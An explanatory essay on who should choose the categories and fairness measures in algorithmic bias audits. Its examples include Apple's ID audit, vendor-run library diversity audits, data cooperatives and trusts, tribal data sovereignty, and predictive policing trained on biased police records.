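Apple's IDs in Wallet feature lets residents of some US states add their official ID to an iPhone. Apple used differential privacy to study whether this process worked less well for some groups. According to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*, people had to opt in, each phone analyzed its owner's data instead of sending them to a central server, and Apple kept data for no more than 90 days. Experts convened by Partnership on AI to discuss the method supported several of these choices, but concluded that privacy protection did not adequately address the risks of collecting demographic data, let alone those of algorithmic bias. Apple's users could decide whether to take part, which is different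 from deciding what the audit should measure.

### When vendors choose the categories

Audits of library books show what happens when companies choose the categories, although the labels describe books rather than people. Many American public libraries pay book distributors to measure how diverse their collections are. In *Algorithms in the Stacks*, Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 99 library workers and interviewed 14. About two-thirds of those surveyed said their library had done a diversity audit, and 60% of these had used a commercial one.

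The vendor's software compares a library's catalog with standard subject headings and, usually, the vendor's own lists of diverse books. It then reports how many books fall into each category. The three main vendors all treat "Indigenous" as a single category. A librarian who serves a Tribal Nation objected that vendors assume a book about the Cherokee has something to do with the Mandan people of North Dakota. Another librarian had to check in-house how well the collection served a growing Bengali population because the vendors' categories were too broad.

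Some labels were odd. One audit counted *What Really Happened in Wuhan*, an Australian journalist's book about the origins of COVID-19, under "Asian Interest". A respondent complained that a vendor put books about basketball only in its "Black interest" category. Librarians can't easily find out why, because two of the three vendors don't disclose their exact criteria.

The vendors also sell the books that their audits recommend. Half of the respondents were at least somewhat concerned about this conflict of interest. One was unconcerned because the company behind the audit, collectionHQ, doesn't sell books. But Baker & Taylor, one of the country's largest book distributors, owns collectionHQ.

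Many librarians still found the audits useful. About 90% of those who answered said the audits were effective at producing quick results, and 82% said they were effective at producing evidence to show other people. Some used comparisons with the average library to answer critics who accused them of stocking extreme books. The survey relied on volunteers, so these percentages may not represent libraries in general.

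Walsh and colleagues want vendors to disclose their methods and let libraries adapt the categories. Baker & Taylor already lets a library remove a book from a category, and if enough libraries do so, the company removes it for everyone. This modest form of shared control lets librarians correct mistakes, but only the vendor can divide the single "Indigenous" category.

### Data cooperatives and data trusts

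Andrus and Villeneuve propose two arrangements that would move such decisions outside the company. In a **data cooperative**, people pool their data voluntarily and govern them together. In a **data trust**, they give an independent trustee responsibility for the data, including any agreements to share them. The proposal leaves many practical details open, but borrowers who wanted to check a lender might organize themselves like this:

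| Decision | Data cooperative | Data trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which racial categories to use | Members debate the list and vote on it | The trustee sets the list after consulting members |
| Who may use the data | Members vote on the lender's request | The trustee negotiates a contract and can end it |
| Which fairness measure to use | Members choose, perhaps with a statistician's advice | The trustee chooses in the members' interests |
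| What an unhappy member can do | Campaign for a change or withdraw | Complain to the trustee or withdraw |

The outcome of an audit could depend on who chooses the fairness measure. The lender with 2,000 old loans could choose calibration and pass. A cooperative of borrowers would have good reason to choose equality of opportunity, which the lender would fail.

These arrangements can also use encryption. A trust could hold the race labels while the lender held the loan decisions, and they could calculate totals together much as LinkedIn's two teams do. Unlike at LinkedIn, an outside body with duties to the borrowers would control the labels.

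Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that this would reduce the risk of surveillance but not remove it. If a trust pays people for their data, those who need the money most may give up the most privacy. A company that builds a model from members' data can also apply it to people who never joined.

### Tribal data and "blood quantum"

Indigenous peoples already govern the collection, access and use of data about themselves under the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty. Andrus and Villeneuve point to tribes that have led their own data collection and resisted "blood quantum" standards imposed from outside.

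Blood quantum rules base membership on the fraction of a person's ancestry that counts as Native. If a rule requires at least one quarter, a woman with one fully Native grandparent and three non-Native ones qualifies, but her child with a non-Native man would not, because the child's fraction is one eighth. The child could grow up on the reservation, speak the language and take part in every ceremony without changing that fraction. A tribe that defines its own membership can give weight to those ties instead.

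A tribe may also decide to keep a blood quantum rule, as some have. Community control changes who decides, but it doesn't guarantee that outsiders, or every member, will like the result.

The example of tribal citizenship is harder to extend to other groups. Tribal governments can set citizenship rules and answer to their citizens for them, but Black and Asian Americans have no comparable body. Tribal citizenship also differs from observed race. A shopkeeper may follow customers around because they look Native, without knowing whether they are tribal citizens, so an auditor studying that shop would still need to know how its customers look to others.

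### Guidelines for companies

McCullough and Villeneuve (2025), in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, turn some of these ideas into advice for organizations that collect their own data. They ask organizations to prioritize self-identification, agree on a definition of fairness with the people affected, seek continuing consent and concentrate on the groups most at risk. Their scale of participation has four levels:

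- **Consult:** the company asks people for their views, for example in a questionnaire, but makes all the decisions.
- **Involve:** people take part in group discussions and have some influence.
- **Collaborate:** people and the company decide on the process together.
- **Empower:** people decide on the process, with advice from the company.

The guidelines also separate baseline requirements from recommended practices. At the planning stage, a company can meet the baseline by learning about affected communities from published research and intermediaries, while the recommended practice is to involve the communities directly. A company can therefore meet the baseline without letting people decide anything except whether to take part. McCullough and Villeneuve themselves warn of "participation washing", in which an organization consults people to create an appearance of approval.

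According to Partnership on AI's *Creating Equitable AI Systems with the Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, a working group of 16 experts from six countries drafted the guidelines. The group included academics, advocates, and people from Apple and Google DeepMind. After public comments, the drafters added collective rights to their definition of data justice, which had covered only individuals. Partnership on AI ended its demographic data project when it released the final version in January 2025, and it did not name any company that had adopted the guidelines.

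### Examining how police produced the data

Even a community that controls its race labels may miss discrimination if other data are wrong. Some critics therefore recommend studying racism instead of race. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that research comparing what groups do, rather than how institutions treat them, can lead people to blame groups for their own oppression.

Predictive policing systems use past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. If two districts, one mostly Black and one mostly White, each have 100 offenses a month, but police patrol the Black district more heavily, they might record 40 offenses there and only 20 in the White district. A model trained on these records would predict 40 and 20. An auditor who compared the predictions with later records, made under the same patrols, would find the model equally accurate for both districts.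 The error is in the recorded offenses, which are Y, the outcome that the model predicts, so it remains even if every race label is correct.

If the department then moves more officers to the Black district, it will record even more offenses there, which will seem to confirm the forecast. A researcher has to examine how the police produced their records to discover the mistake.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines 13 American jurisdictions where police developed or used a predictive system during a period that overlapped with official investigations or court-supervised reforms of corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. The systems did not necessarily use the available data, and secrecy about them often prevented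 the researchers from establishing more.

From 2012, Chicago police used versions of a "Strategic Subject List", which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender. Most of the variables came from arrest records, not convictions. The Justice Department found that officers had written false reports, some of which led to false arrests and convictions. When the city released the data in 2017, the list contained 398,684 people, including 56% of the city's Black men under 30. More than a third of those listed had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score.

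A study by the research organization RAND found that an early version of the list did not reduce gun violence. People on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have a police contact recorded during the following year. Those contacts created new records, which could start a feedback loop.

Vendors have tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the most suspect data. PredPol, for example, excluded drug offenses and traffic citations because officers have so much discretion over them. Richardson and colleagues reply that police also have discretion over how they record other crimes. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012, though there is no evidence that a predictive system used those records. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, argues that researchers should work on detecting and correcting biases in police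 data instead of rejecting it outright. That is reasonable if they have an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, but without one they have no good way to know how large a correction to make.

Studying racism directly complements race labels more than it replaces them. The American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois used the Chicago police department's own records of stops to conclude that officers disproportionately subjected Black residents to unlawful stops. To reach that conclusion, it needed to know the race of the people stopped. Without race labels, investigators could have shown that officers falsified reports, but not that the harm fell mainly on Black and Latino residents.

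### Interviews and refusing to use a system

Interviews can reveal problems that statistics don't show. A bank's statistics might show that it refuses more Hispanic applicants, and interviews might reveal that staff keep asking them for extra documents. McCullough and Villeneuve also recommend interviews or focus groups for groups so small that publishing statistics would threaten people's privacy. This would help with some groups that researchers usually put in "Other". But ten interviews can't establish how common a problem is, and the people most willing to talk may have had unusual experiences.

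For some systems, such as pretrial risk scores, the bigger question is whether anyone should use them at all. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend giving communities a clear way to challenge a system's existence, and withdrawing the system if its developers can't correct the bias. Richardson and colleagues likewise want the public to be able to reject predictive policing.

Chicago's list was a good candidate for rejection because it exposed people to more police attention without reducing violence. The choice is harder when someone has to make the decision anyway, as in lending. McCullough and Villeneuve sensibly ask whether people would have a fair alternative.

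### Would community control work?

Community control leaves open the question of who represents a group. Ana Reyes, the Dominican New Yorker, could plausibly join a Dominican, Hispanic or Black cooperative. If she joined a Hispanic one in which 90% of members were not Black, those members could vote for a single Hispanic category, which would hide the discrimination she faces as a Black woman. An elected board might serve people like her no better than a company would unless the rules protected minorities within the group.

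People also disagree about what communal control means. Partnership on AI's *Knowing the Risks* describes a 2021 workshop in which participants planned an imaginary "data coalition". Some saw control over one's own data as a step toward Indigenous data sovereignty. Others thought that letting individuals "vote" with their data would only reinforce the individualism of existing systems.

When communities choose their own categories, their data can be harder to compare. If one cooperative records "Dominican" and another "Hispanic", an auditor can still compare them by counting "Dominican" as "Hispanic". This works less well when membership rules differ. A list of a tribe's citizens may leave out many people who tick "American Indian" on a form and include some who don't. The library audits used standard categories, which allowed libraries to compare themselves with others but suited few communities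 well.

Voluntary membership creates a larger difficulty because members may not be representative of all applicants. Suppose a lender refuses 25% of its 10,000 Black applicants. If 12% of the refused applicants and 6% of the approved applicants join a cooperative, it will have 300 refused members and 450 approved ones, and its data will show a refusal rate of 40%. A cooperative made up only of Black applicants would also need data on other applicants to measure a racial gap in refusal rates.

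Good consent procedures and self-identification take time and money, and McCullough and Villeneuve expect their advice to be easier for large organizations to follow. They also regard participation as work that organizations should recognize. The trustee may hesitate to embarrass the lender if the lender funds the trust, but the poorest members may not be able to join if members have to fund it themselves. Participants in the 2021 workshop thought such systems would need clear and consistent government support. That support looks unlikely from federal agencies that are abandoning disparate-impact rules.

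Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that cooperatives or trusts will form unless outside pressure pushes companies to act. They are somewhat encouraged that Meta and Airbnb have explored using third parties to hold data for fairness assessments. But Airbnb's outside firm did not represent the users it labeled, and Airbnb still decided what to measure.

Borrowers could start without a lender's cooperation by pooling their own applications and refusal letters. The documents would show which members were refused, but not their scores or how the lender treated people who had not joined. A law could require lenders to give this information to an independent trust, much as New York City already requires employers to publish audits of their hiring tools.
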